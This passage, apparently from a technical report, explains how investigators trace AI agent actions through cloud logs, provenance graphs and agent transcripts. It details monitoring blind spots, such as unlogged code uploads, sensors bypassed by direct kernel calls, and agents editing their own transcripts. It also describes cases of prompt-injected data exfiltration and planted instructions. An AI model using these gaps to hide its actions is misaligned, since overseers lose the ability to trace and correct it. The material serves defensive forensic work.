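A careless developer could also cause false names in the log without any agent misbehaving. Functions sometimes reuse a credential from one call to the next to save time. Because the source identity is fixed for the session, reads by run-89 would then appear in the shop's log under run-88. An investigator would know to look further if the name were missing, but might accept a wrong name and stop searching.

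### Expired credentials and shared roles

KEY-3 stopped working no later than 23:00:06, because a session obtained through role chaining lasts at most an hour, according to Elastic's *AWS STS Role Chaining* (2024). Any successful read after that time must have used a different credential. KEY-3's log entries remain available after it expires, for as long as the log is kept. The network address in record E is another check. If KEY-3 had also appeared with an address outside AWS, it would probably mean that someone had copied the credential out of the function.

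Failed attempts leave a less complete trace. According to AWS, when a role in one account tries to assume a role in another and is refused, the target account's log has no entry. If the agent had tried and failed to assume roles at ten other shops before reaching this one, only the delivery company's log could reveal those attempts.

With short-lived credentials, an investigator often can't tell which run took an action. If forty agents share one harness session, named "agent", and nobody sets a source identity, the investigator can still join the five records, but record A could have come from any of forty runs. If the harness saved the request ID that Lambda returned with its reply, the investigator can match 8c1e to the right run. Otherwise the investigator has only the times, and three agents that looked up invoices in the same second would be hard to tell apart.

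Administrators can prevent much of this. The policy on a role can require a particular session name or source identity, so that AWS refuses any request to assume the role without it. This is more dependable than asking every developer to remember the convention, but a function that fails to supply the required value will stop working.

### What is on by default

Cloud providers usually turn on control-plane logs by default but leave customers to enable data-plane logs, because reads and writes vastly outnumber administrative changes. In AWS, CloudTrail calls control-plane records management events and data-plane records data events.

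| Log | Default | Kept for | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history (control plane) | On, free | 90 days | Nearly all data events; the code and environment variables that someone uploads to a function |
| CloudTrail data events (data plane) | Off, extra charge | As long as the customer chooses | Contents of files; a function's input and output |
| Function log | On, if the function's role has permission to write it | Indefinitely | Anything the code did not print |
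| Network flow log | Off, extra charge | As long as the customer chooses | Contents of traffic; server names; which function made the connection |

With these defaults, records A and E wouldn't exist. The shop would know that someone from the delivery company's account assumed shop-reader at 22:00:06, and the delivery company would know that its function ran for about four seconds. Neither could tell whether the function read any files, or which ones. AWS's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?* recommends turning on data events, but this doesn't recover records of calls that have already happened.

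AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the event history as immutable, so it should be hard to tamper with. Searching it is slow because each search covers only one account and one Region (AWS's name for a geographic group of data centres) and can filter on only one attribute besides time. A company that wants to keep more than 90 days of records or search many accounts together has to set up its own copy beforehand.

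The control-plane log has a second gap, which matters if the agent can create or change functions. CloudTrail records that someone updated a function's code, but not the new code. An agent could upload a program, run it and delete the function, and the log would record the upload and the deletion, but not the program or its execution. If the function still exists, Lambda stores its current code, so an investigator should download it before a developer replaces it with a fixed version.

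Data events can cover reads, writes and deletions of stored files and each call to a function. Customers can filter these events to reduce their bill. One of the example filters in AWS's *Logging data events* leaves out the individual files in a bulk deletion. With that filter, if an agent deletes 300 invoices in one request, the log has a single entry for all of them. Charging for detailed logs has hampered investigators before. In the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft email accounts, many victims lacked the premium logs that recorded which messages the attackers had opened.

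Lambda functions send logs to CloudWatch by default, but only if the execution role has the permissions listed in AWS's *Sending Lambda function logs to CloudWatch Logs*. Entries can take five to ten minutes to appear, and CloudWatch keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period, as many do to save money. According to AWS's *Working with log groups and log streams*, AWS typically takes up to 72 hours to delete expired entries, and if the customer lengthens the retention period before they are deleted, they remain until the new date. An investigator who arrives a day after entries expire should therefore lengthen the retention period before doing anything else.

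On Lambda Managed Instances, a newer variant of Lambda, one environment can handle several calls at once and mix their output in one log. AWS's *Configuring CloudWatch log groups* recommends including the request ID in each entry so that readers can tell which call produced it.

Flow logs record the addresses, ports and traffic volume of network connections. They would help if the shop suspected that fetch-invoices had sent the salaries to an outside server, because CloudTrail records requests to AWS and not ordinary internet traffic. But they cover only functions that the customer has attached to its own private network. Several functions can also share one network interface, so, as AWS acknowledges, the log can't show which function or call produced the traffic. According to AWS, each entry may combine up to ten minutes of traffic by default, and this run lasted five seconds. AWS's *Flow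 log record examples* includes an entry that marks skipped data, and one such entry can represent several unrecorded connections.

Lambda also rules out the kernel sensors that can watch a Kubernetes pod, because it blocks tools that need elevated privileges, including eBPF, the Linux mechanism many sensors depend on. One of the substitutes AWS suggests runs inside the function and intercepts calls to the standard C library. It logs the server name and address for each connection, which identifies the exact call that made it. It doesn't work for languages such as Go that usually build the library's functions into the program. It also runs in the same environment as the agent's programs, and a program that calls the kernel directly would bypass it.

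Azure and Google Cloud divide their logs in much the same way. Azure keeps its control-plane log, called the activity log, for 90 days, and customers have to switch on most data-plane logging. Output from Azure functions usually goes to the monitoring service Application Insights, which may keep only a sample of the entries when traffic is heavy. Google Cloud keeps records of administrative activity for 400 days, and customers can't turn them off. Its data access logs are off by default for most services and, once on, last 30 days unless the customer extends the period. When one Google service account acts through another, a single audit entry can list the whole chain of accounts, so an investigator may not need to join separate records as the shop did.

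### Research on investigating from logs alone

Ben-Shimol, Grolman and colleagues (2024), in *Observability and Incident Response in Managed Serverless Environments Using Ontology-Based Log Monitoring*, tested how well people can investigate when CloudTrail is their main source. They ran an airline booking application with twelve Lambda functions on AWS and simulated its customers with a script. In about 2% of the simulated runs, they altered a function to attack the application. One altered function made huge numbers of pointless database requests to run up the bill, and another copied booking data to a public storage folder.

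Their software turns the log entries into a graph that shows the requests between functions, folders and roles. It uses request and event IDs to match the record of a call to the record of its execution, as in steps 4 and 5. In a study with 39 participants, people who used the graph investigated alerts faster and up to 18% more accurately than those who used a baseline tool. The software needs no access to the application's code or data, which suits an outside investigator.

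The conditions were favourable, though, because Ben-Shimol and colleagues had switched on data events for every resource and both attacks consisted of requests to AWS services. If the altered function had sent the bookings to a server outside AWS, CloudTrail would have recorded the read but not the transfer.

*CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) helps in deciding whether to spend a limited budget on identity records or network records. Srinivasan and Paramadilok listed the details an investigator would want about every access decision, such as who requested access, to what, and whether the system granted it. They then checked how many of these details five public datasets contained. Identity-centred logs contained 64% to 75% of them, and network-centred logs contained 18% to 30%. That favours buying data events before flow logs. The figures count only whether a detail is present. Srinivasan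 and Paramadilok make clear that the figures don't measure whether records can be joined, which was the harder part of the salary case.

The same paper proposes writing such a record for every request at the gateway that approves it, outside the workload. This reduced the test gateway's throughput by 1.9% to 3.0%. The paper also reports experiments on capturing memory from containers. When a program started a capture and killed the container at the same moment, the evidence was lost in all 1,000 trials, but it survived in all 1,000 when the kill had to wait for the capture. A Lambda customer can't capture a function's memory from outside, but can make the function copy its temporary files to storage before it returns. That would preserve a downloaded script unless the function crashes or times out first.

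Other researchers have focused on the reliability of the logs. *FaaSMT* (2025) records the calls between functions and uses a tree of cryptographic hashes to reveal later tampering with the record. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) looks for functions under an attacker's control in AWS logs. Neither adds details missing from the logs. To capture those, researchers have had to record activity from within the function itself, as the ALASTOR system does.

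### What agent platforms record about identity

Cloud providers now sell agent services that give each agent its own identity. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, this is an identity for a program instead of a person. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* calls it a workload identity. AgentCore also stores the credentials the agent uses to reach AWS resources and outside services on a user's behalf.

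CloudTrail can record the use of many parts of the platform, including the sandbox that runs an agent's code, its browser, its memory and the vault for its tokens. The vault's entries could fill the gap left when a proxy holds an agent's tokens and only the proxy is visible to the outside service. These are all data events, so CloudTrail doesn't record them until the customer pays for them. AWS also logs requests to its server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

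The log may still not show whom an agent was acting for. Ellin (2026), in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, describes a user who asks an agent to list some storage folders. By default, the request appears in CloudTrail under a name like "agentcore-bot", with no mention of the user. Ellin writes for Teleport, which sells a remedy, but the description fits how roles work. AWS logs the role that made the request and can identify the person behind it only if the operator passes that information along.

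CloudTrail has fields for recording delegation. One identifies the employee for whom a program acts, if the company manages its staff accounts through AWS. Another gives the account number of a software vendor with delegated access to a customer's account, which would let the customer distinguish the vendor's actions from those of its own staff. Neither field identifies a run. An agent with one workload identity may carry out a thousand runs in a night, so the operator still has to put the run's identifier into the session name or source identity.

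### What only the provider has

Lambda runs functions in microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. *New Kids* (2026), a study of serverless platforms, reports that one of AWS's physical hosts can hold up to 4,000 microVMs. Only AWS could find out which host ran fetch-invoices, whether any of the function's memory or temporary files survived, and what its network traffic looked like from outside. AWS doesn't appear to publish which of these records it keeps or for how long. An investigator is unlikely to receive a copy of the host because so many customers share it.

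How to ask depends on the investigator's relationship with the provider. The delivery company is the customer, so it can open a support case and request help from AWS's incident response team. The shop can do the same for its own account, but it would normally have to ask the delivery company for that company's records or go to court. A victim with no AWS account can report the incident to AWS's abuse team, which may suspend the account responsible but will probably not share what it finds. Police and prosecutors can demand records through a warrant or court order. In the United States they can first send a preservation request, which obliges the provider to keep the records it has while they obtain the order.

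Any of these requests should include the account number, the Region, the request IDs and the exact times, since a provider can hardly search by a description of what the agent did. It should also go out quickly, because a preservation request applies only to what exists when it arrives, and Lambda may discard an idle function's environment within minutes.

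## Provenance graphs for short-lived workloads: ALASTOR and related systems

To trace the salary files back to run-88, an investigator had to match identifiers across five records. There are far more records inside a single machine, but they are easier to join because the kernel starts every process and opens every file. Security researchers use these records to build provenance graphs. The idea comes from databases, where provenance means the origin of a piece of data. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes how to extend it to a whole computer, from startup to shutdown.

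### Building and tracing a graph

The agent in pod tidy-41 downloaded a script, ran it and uploaded a file before the harness deleted the pod at 10:04 p.m. Suppose that a runtime sensor had exported the pod's system calls, and that the script had also written an index to a disk shared by several pods, where a mailing program later read it.

Software builds the graph by creating a node for each process, file and outside address. Each successful system call adds an edge in the direction that data or control moved. A read adds an edge from the file to the process, a write adds one from the process to the file, and starting a program adds one from the parent process to the child. The events below produce a graph with eight nodes and nine edges.

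| Edge | Time | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01:05 | shell | curl (a download program) | Start |
| 2 | 10:01:06 | outside server | curl | Receive |
| 3 | 10:01:07 | curl | clean.py | Write |
| 4 | 10:01:10 | shell | Python | Start |
| 5 | 10:01:11 | clean.py | Python | Read |
| 6 | 10:02:30 | clients.csv | Python | Read |
| 7 | 10:03:00 | Python | outside server | Send |
| 8 | 10:03:20 | Python | index.txt | Write |
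| 9 | 10:20:00 | index.txt | mailing program | Read |

Tracing backward means following edges against their direction, and only to earlier times. The harmful event here is the upload, edge 7.

1. Python sent the upload. The earlier edges into Python are 4, 5 and 6, which lead to the shell, clean.py and clients.csv.
2. Before Python read clean.py, one edge led into that file. Edge 3 leads to curl.
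3. Before curl wrote the file, edges 1 and 2 led into curl, from the shell and the outside server.
4. No earlier edge leads into the server. None leads into the shell either, because its commands came from the harness on another machine. The trace ends.

So the script came from the same server that later received the upload, and clients.csv is the only data file the upload could have contained data from. Without the time rule, edge 7 would lead from the server back to Python, and the upload would appear to be one of its own causes.

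Tracing forward from clean.py shows what else the script affected. Python read the script at 10:01:11, so the trace includes every later edge out of Python, which adds the upload and the index. From the index, edge 9 leads to the mailing program, which ran in another pod 16 minutes after tidy-41 disappeared. The company would have to check what that program sent.

An edge means only that influence was possible, since the sensor recorded no file contents.

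### ALASTOR

Most tools that built such graphs covered one machine, whereas a serverless application may spread a single customer's request over several functions in different containers. Some tools also saved space by deleting the history of processes that had ended and no longer affected anything. With functions that run for milliseconds, that would delete almost the whole record. Datta, Polinsky and colleagues (2022), in *ALASTOR*, adapted the method to these conditions. Their system works as follows:

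1. When a request reaches a function, the container starts a process for the function's code. The Linux tool `strace` records the system calls of that process and its children.
2. A proxy inside the container records the function's web requests, including encrypted ones, which it decrypts on the way.
3. Another tool lists which process is using which network port. This links each web request to the process that sent it.
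4. The collector combines these records into a local graph and labels it with the request's ID.
5. A central service regularly fetches the local graphs and joins them using the log of the platform's gateway, which handles every request from one function to another.

The joined graph keeps containers that no longer exist and marks them as terminated. Datta and colleagues call this dead provenance. The system orders events in different containers by the sequence of requests between them, so small clock differences don't affect the order. When a container receives a termination signal, it sends any data the central service has not yet fetched before shutting down. But Linux doesn't let a program react to a forced kill, so the last few events could still be lost that way.

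The main test used Hello, Retail!, a demonstration online shop from the retailer Nordstrom, with 13 functions and four data stores. Datta and colleagues planted backdoors in two functions and sent two malicious requests. The first made the function that authorises credit cards download a script called sqldump.sh. The second reached the same container, which the platform had kept for reuse, and made the function run the script. The script copied the credit card database, and the stolen data left through the shop's ordinary chain of functions. The joined graph shows that the first request wrote sqldump.sh and the second executed it, so a backward trace from the database copy leads through the script to the first request and the attacker's server.

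The ALASTOR paper repeats the attack on AWS with Epsagon, a commercial tracing tool. Epsagon drew the same diagram for the theft as for an ordinary purchase. The only sign of the attack was that the authorising function took 116 milliseconds instead of 2. CloudTrail would leave a similar gap, because it can record two calls to a function but not a file that one call leaves behind for the next. An agent could create the same unrecorded link by accident if one run saved a script in a reused container and a later run picked it up.

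In another attack, a request skipped the credit card check. The resulting graph had 49 nodes, compared with 69 for a normal purchase, because the authorising function's local graph was missing. The graph of the theft had 76 nodes. An investigator can read graphs of this size by eye. The tests are good evidence of what ALASTOR records, but the researchers had planted both attacks themselves, so the results reveal little about how easily someone would find an unfamiliar attack.

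Two of ALASTOR's design choices would leave gaps in an agent investigation. ALASTOR discards failed system calls, so its graph would omit an agent's unsuccessful attempts to open protected files. The published algorithm also bases file edges on the mode in which a program opened the file. If the program opened it for both reading and writing, the graph gets only a write edge, and a backward trace would miss whatever the program had read from it.

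The collector also runs inside the container it monitors, so an attacker who takes over the container can stop the collector or erase log entries still held there. Datta and colleagues suggest collecting more often and adding cryptographic commitments that would expose deletions. They built the system on OpenFaaS, an open-source platform whose request handler they could modify with about 75 lines of code. On a commercial platform, the provider would probably have to run the central service, because the service needs the gateway's log.

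### Repeated names in containers

Linux gives each container its own namespaces, which are separate sets of process numbers, file paths and network addresses. A collector inside a container handles only one set of names, but a sensor on the host receives events from every container, so the names collide. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) shows how namespaces affect a provenance graph.

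In Chen and colleagues' example, a shell in a container starts a child process, which reads /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Linux system's users. The child's process ID is 3030 on the host but 10 inside the container. Linux's standard audit log records the start of process 10 and then the actions of process 3030. A graph built from that log has two unconnected nodes for one process, a problem the researchers call fragmentation. A backward trace from the process that read the file therefore stops before it reaches the shell.

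The opposite error is to treat different files as the same one. If another process reads /etc/passwd on the host itself, the log records the same path for both files, and the graph merges them. This problem could be severe with agents, because operators often start many sandboxes from one image. If forty agents each write their own /tmp/clean.py, a naive graph shows a single file written by all forty, and a trace of any one run may include events from the others.

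CLARION translates process numbers with a kernel module. For files, it detects when a new container switches to its own root directory and prefixes every later path with that directory's path on the host. For connections, it records how the host rewrites addresses and ports as traffic enters and leaves the container. It also marks which container each graph node belongs to.

Chen and colleagues compared CLARION with SPADE, the tool it extends. With four NGINX web servers running under Docker, they counted 7,492 edge errors in SPADE's graph of about 119,000 edges. Under Mesos, another container system, they counted 30,304 errors in a graph of about 67,000 edges. These counts are minimums because they checked only process starts and file opens.

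They also reproduced three known attacks on Docker. In one, the uncorrected graph showed that the attacker had altered a system library on the host, but the altered library was in the container. An investigator relying on that graph would have examined the wrong file. In an attack with a single malicious process, the correction did little more than show that the process was in a container.

### Dependency explosion

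Even a graph with correct names can be of little use if one process reads many files. Suppose a program converts 300 invoices overnight, reading each one and writing a new copy before it opens the next. Each copy depends on only one invoice, but the graph shows the program as a single node, so a backward trace from the last copy reaches all 300 invoices. Across all the copies, the graph implies 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 dependencies, of which 300 are real. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and it means that if the first invoice was malicious, every copy looks suspect.

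The usual remedy is to split the program into units of work. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) analysed programs to find these units, so that an output depends on the inputs in its own unit and on any units that feed into it. If each invoice is a unit, the 45,150 dependencies fall to 300. *DisProTrack* (Satapathy, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used a kernel module to identify units in serverless applications as they run.

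Datta and colleagues argue that serverless functions need no such splitting because each request already gets its own short-lived process, and they report that dependency explosion doesn't arise in ALASTOR. Xi, Wan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *ERINYES*, where they list dependency explosion among the problems of current serverless methods and propose analysing provenance request by request. Reused containers may explain the disagreement, since files left in them can link otherwise unrelated requests.

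Splitting an agent's provenance graph at each turn of its loop would delete true edges, even though the harness looks like the overnight program and each turn looks like a natural unit. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so the 40th command has 39 tool results among its inputs, along with the user's request and the standing instructions. Splitting removed false dependencies for the invoice program, but the agent's dependencies are real, at least in the sense that the model received all of that text. The unsplit graph is correct but nearly useless for finding out what led to an action. If the delivery company's agent had read 40 documents before it deleted the furniture shop's invoices, a backward trace would reach all 40 without distinguishing the note that called the files "copies only, safe to remove".

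A graph built only from system calls may include documents that the model never received. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that cuts tool results to fit a budget and later drops older turns. An operator that saves the exact text of each model request could remove the edges linking those documents to the model.

Several projects try to narrow the dependency from the whole context to specific parts of it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives each argument of a tool call its own edges from the user's prompt or the earlier tool calls that supplied the value. *LMLineage* (2026) links each sentence of the output to the input passages with the most similar meaning. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) looks for actions with no valid path back to the context, such as a command containing a file name that the model invented.

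These methods are better at finding where a value came from than why the agent acted. In the invoice case, all 300 file names in the deletion command came from the folder listing, so argument-level tracing would point to the listing. But the note was probably the reason for the deletion, even though it supplied none of the names.

Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes, or examine which words the model attended to. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that these methods often give inconsistent results. Many also give too much credit to repeated text, so a planted instruction that the agent had copied into its memory could look better supported than it was.

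### Joining system events to the model's messages

In the tidy-41 graph, the backward trace ended at the shell because the sensor had no record of the conversation that produced the commands. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record both sides without changing the agent's code. Their tool uses eBPF to read messages to and from the model inside the encryption library, just before the library encrypts them or just after it decrypts them. It also records the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It then joins the two streams using three signals:

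- Process lineage: the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- Time: the action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the joined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent read /etc/passwd and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which covered the attack from the web page to the upload. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Zheng and colleagues also recorded six agents working together, and 3,153 events remained after merging, so a team of agents could still produce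 more than a person can easily read.

This design works best when the harness and its tools run on the same machine, as they usually do for a coding agent on a developer's laptop. The harness for tidy-41 ran on a different machine, so the operator would need one sensor on tidy-41's node to capture the script and another on the harness machine to capture the model's messages. Neither process lineage nor a half-second window can reliably link the two sets of records, so both would need a shared identifier, much as ALASTOR uses the gateway's request IDs.

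Delayed actions are hard to trace to an agent even on one machine. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious script to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts the script. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and the time window has closed by then. AgentLoupe therefore labels a process when that process sends a prompt to the model, and copies the label to any file the process writes. When cron later opens the script, the new process and its connections take on the label.

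Bao and colleagues tested this attack and another in which one session plants an instruction in a file that a later session obeys. AgentLoupe linked both attacks to their origin. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss these links, but leave a direct comparison for future work. To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label that points to the old one. In the cron test, however, five exchanges with the model shared one label, so in a long run that begins with one request, the label may identify the run but not the step. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

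*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also marks processes and files, but not the model's messages. It adds a rule for short-lived helper programs that when a child process ends, its parent takes on its mark. This keeps a brief script connected to the agent that launched it. The rule deliberately overstates influence, since the parent may have received nothing from the child. In tidy-41, the shell would inherit a mark from every command it ran and pass it to every later command.

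*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) collects provenance from the application instead of the kernel. It extends PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, with nodes for prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions. A developer adds a line of code to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software records their inputs and outputs.

The demonstration uses a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics simulation scores several control settings and an agent chooses among them. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an investigator can retrieve the exact prompt and response behind it, trace the scores back to the sensor data, and trace forward to the layers that choice influenced. Since each decision feeds into the next, the forward trace covers the rest of the print, which may run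 to thousands of layers. The evaluation consists of five such queries and includes no performance figures. The live connection between the printer and the simulation was still under development.

PROV-AGENT would have recorded the link between a model's reply and the tool call that followed, which AgentSight has to infer. But it depends on developers to mark every tool, and it records a tool's declared inputs and outputs. If the tool is a shell that runs a downloaded script, the script's actions would be missing, so an investigator of tidy-41 would also need kernel records.

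### Load, storage and reading the graph

The added running time depends heavily on how many system calls a program makes.

| System | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| ALASTOR | Hello, Retail! functions | 13.74% on average |
| ALASTOR | Text analysis function with many file operations | 99.8% |
| CLARION, with the audit system it needs | Starting each of ten shop services 100 times | 3.0% to 15.0% |
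| AgentSight | Three coding tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Three coding tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Test workloads on two types of processor | 0.2% to 3.5% |

Bao and colleagues note that on longer agent tasks, ordinary variation in the network and in the number of model calls outweighs the overhead.

Storage estimates vary widely. Datta and colleagues calculate that logs for 30 million requests a month would take about 6.57 GB after filtering and compression, or roughly 220 bytes per request. The logs shrink this much because an online shop's functions do nearly the same thing every time. An agent that writes new code for each task would produce much less repetitive logs, which would compress less well. Chen and colleagues collected 181.75 GB of raw logs in 24 hours from ten services in a demonstration shop. At that rate, keeping 30 days of logs would take about 5.5 TB.

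When events arrive faster than the software can process them, some are lost. A lost event does more damage in a graph than in a list. If the sensor on tidy-41's node had missed only one of the nine events, edge 3, where curl wrote clean.py, the backward trace from the upload would still have found the script but not the server it came from, where the attack originated.

Chen and colleagues treat attacks that deliberately overload the recorder as out of scope. AgentSight reduces the load by keeping only events from the agent and its descendants and discarding the rest in the kernel, so it misses the cron job. Cui and colleagues point to two earlier systems, eAudit and TAPAS, which use buffering and graph partitioning to deal with event loss and the overhead of live analysis. AgentLoupe flags incomplete captured messages, so an investigator can tell that something is missing.

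With one container per function, ALASTOR could not keep up with more than 200 requests a second and began dropping customers' requests. The unmodified platform began dropping requests at about the same load but still processed more of them. When the platform could add containers, ALASTOR handled 500 requests a second.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) cites slow interpretation and overhead as reasons provenance graphs remain hard to use in real investigations. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited use of forensic provenance analysis to human effort and the complexity of the problem, and expect AI agents to help with both. *Minos* (2026) uses four cooperating agents to trace backward through a graph and judge which events belong to the attack. In tests on 14 attack scenarios from five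 public datasets, it reconstructed attacks more accurately than earlier methods and produced smaller graphs. An investigator would still want to keep the full graph in case the agents had removed relevant events.

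## OpenClaw: what an agent program records about itself

Kernel sensors and provenance graphs help only if someone installed the software before the incident. Many agent programs save their own records, because the harness needs the earlier conversation to continue a task. OpenAI relied on such transcripts when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion. In April 2026 Gruber and Hilgert published a study of what OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, leaves on disk. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a browser and start tasks on a schedule. Its harness is an always-on program called the gateway.

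### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then set up a Debian Linux virtual machine and performed one action at a time, such as installing the program, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event, or having it start a subagent (a temporary second agent that takes over part of a task). After each action, they saved an image of the disk and used a script to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed since the previous image. They filtered out changes caused by the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

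The researchers knew the true inputs, so they could tell where a trace was and whether it was accurate. They examined only the disk, on one operating system, leaving out memory and network traffic, and did not examine how long the evidence lasts.

### The traces

The most useful artifact is the transcript. Each entry has its own identifier and its parent's, so an investigator can put the entries in order. Each tool result includes the output, the time and whether the call failed. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and exit code. If the gateway shortens a long conversation to fit the model, the transcript has a marker at that point.

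OpenClaw also keeps backups of its old settings, the agent's notes to itself, and a history of scheduled tasks. When a user deleted a conversation, the tested version only renamed the transcript. The gateway's log lists the start and end of each tool call under the same identifiers as the transcript, so a call that appears only in the log suggests that someone has edited the transcript. An investigator has to compare the two quickly, because the program deletes the daily logs after 24 hours, according to OpenClaw's *Logging*.

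Some entries are easy to misread. In a subagent's transcript, instructions from the parent agent are labeled "user", so an investigator could blame a person for a request that an agent wrote. With some models, OpenClaw hides tool calls and reasoning from the user, so their presence in the transcript doesn't prove that the user saw them.

OpenClaw has since replaced the text files that Gruber and Hilgert found with a database for each agent, according to its *Session state on disk*. Someone who follows the study's file paths on a current installation may therefore find only old conversations. *Store maintenance and retention* gives a default age limit of 30 days for stale conversation entries.

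### Who started the action

Gruber and Hilgert's scale for an agent's actions runs from directly instructed to self-started. An investigator places an action on the scale by tracing it back through the transcript to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the agent's earlier reasoning.

Scheduled tasks can look self-started because no user message comes just before them, even when a user asked for them weeks earlier. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file of things for the agent to check regularly. An investigator who checked only the schedule could mistake a requested reminder in HEARTBEAT.md for the agent's own idea.

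Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they fixed every setting they controlled. Settings files and directory layouts stayed the same, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. Investigators can therefore use the study to learn where to look, but a missing trace doesn't prove that a user never made a request.

OpenClaw doesn't save the context window, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from other traces. The records of which tools were available are incomplete. The transcript includes edits the agent made to a memory file with its own tools, but not changes the user made in a text editor.

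### What would survive in a deleted container

The study sorts artifacts into five classes, called planes. The researchers tested the classes on artifacts that others had found in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, and in the ChatGPT mobile app. Every artifact fitted, but few would fall outside classes as broad as "what the agent knows". More usefully, the comparison showed that the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly because its researchers had not looked for them.

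Gruber and Hilgert didn't test a container that the operator deletes after a run, so the table below is an analysis based on their classes and OpenClaw's documentation. In one of its two setups, OpenClaw runs entirely inside the container, with no outside storage. The other follows OpenClaw's *Docker* documentation, where the standard configuration keeps the settings and workspace directories on the host machine.

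| Class | Examples | No outside storage | Standard Docker setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Written reasoning, changes of model | Lost; the model provider may have a copy | Survives in the transcript database |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, personality files | Lost, except for anything also in the image or launch script | Survives; the log entries listing available tools are lost |
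| Knowledge and recall | Memory notes, user profile | Lost; parts may appear in requests to the model provider | Latest version survives |
| Communication | Messages, attachments | Lost; the chat service may have a copy | Survives |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks | Lost; other systems may have logged the effects | Survives; the gateway's log is lost |

Without outside storage, an investigator would depend almost entirely on other companies' records. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* notes that model providers receive the messages sent to their models and that chat services store messages on their own servers. Neither would have the memory file the agent read at the time, except for the parts that went into a prompt.

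The standard setup is much better, but its one serious weakness is that the gateway's log is in a temporary directory inside the container and disappears with it. OpenClaw also leaves its tool sandbox off by default, so the agent's shell commands run in the same container as the gateway and can probably reach the transcript database. An agent could therefore alter its own transcript, and routine deletion of the container would remove the log that could reveal the change.

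If the operator deletes only the tool sandbox and the gateway runs elsewhere, as with tidy-41, the transcript and log survive but the sandbox's files don't. In Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, by contrast, the agent's history is inside the sandbox and lasts only until someone removes the sandbox, while files in a directly mounted workspace stay on the host, according to Docker's *Architecture*.

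An operator can also send records to another machine during the run. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry configuration*, once export is on, it sends traces (timed records of model and tool calls) by default, but not logs. Operators have to enable tool arguments, tool results and prompts separately. With the default export, an investigator might learn that the agent ran a shell command at 10:04 but not what the command was.

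### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give formulas for coverage and fidelity. Let R be the set of relevant actions in a run, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and let C be the actions in R about which the record contains at least one detail. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is

ACR = |C| / |R|

where the bars mean the number of actions in the set. For each recorded action i, let nᵢ be the number of details an investigator needs to reconstruct its effect, and kᵢ the number of those details that survive. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share that survives:

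RF = (1 / |C|) × Σ (kᵢ / nᵢ), summed over every action i in C

Suppose a run has 40 relevant actions, and each needs four details: the tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result.

| Number of actions | What the record contains | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All four details | 20 × 4/4 = 20 |
| 10 | No result | 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 |
| 4 | No arguments or result | 4 × 2/4 = 2 |
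| 6 | Nothing | Not counted |

The record covers 34 of the 40 actions, so ACR = 34/40 = 0.85. The contributions add up to 29.5, so RF = 29.5/34 ≈ 0.87. An investigator could fully reconstruct only 20 of the 40 actions, even though both figures exceed 0.8. A stricter measure of fidelity, the share of recorded actions with every detail, would be 20/34 ≈ 0.59. If the run consisted entirely of tool calls and OpenClaw's default export captured only their names and times, ACR would be 1 and RF would be 0.5.

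The result also depends on what counts as an action. In the furniture shop case, the transcript has an ACR of 1 if only tool calls count. If each of the 300 deletions also counts, the transcript covers one action out of 301. Nian and colleagues leave this choice to the system's operator. Computing ACR also requires the true number of actions, which an investigator can't get from the record being measured.

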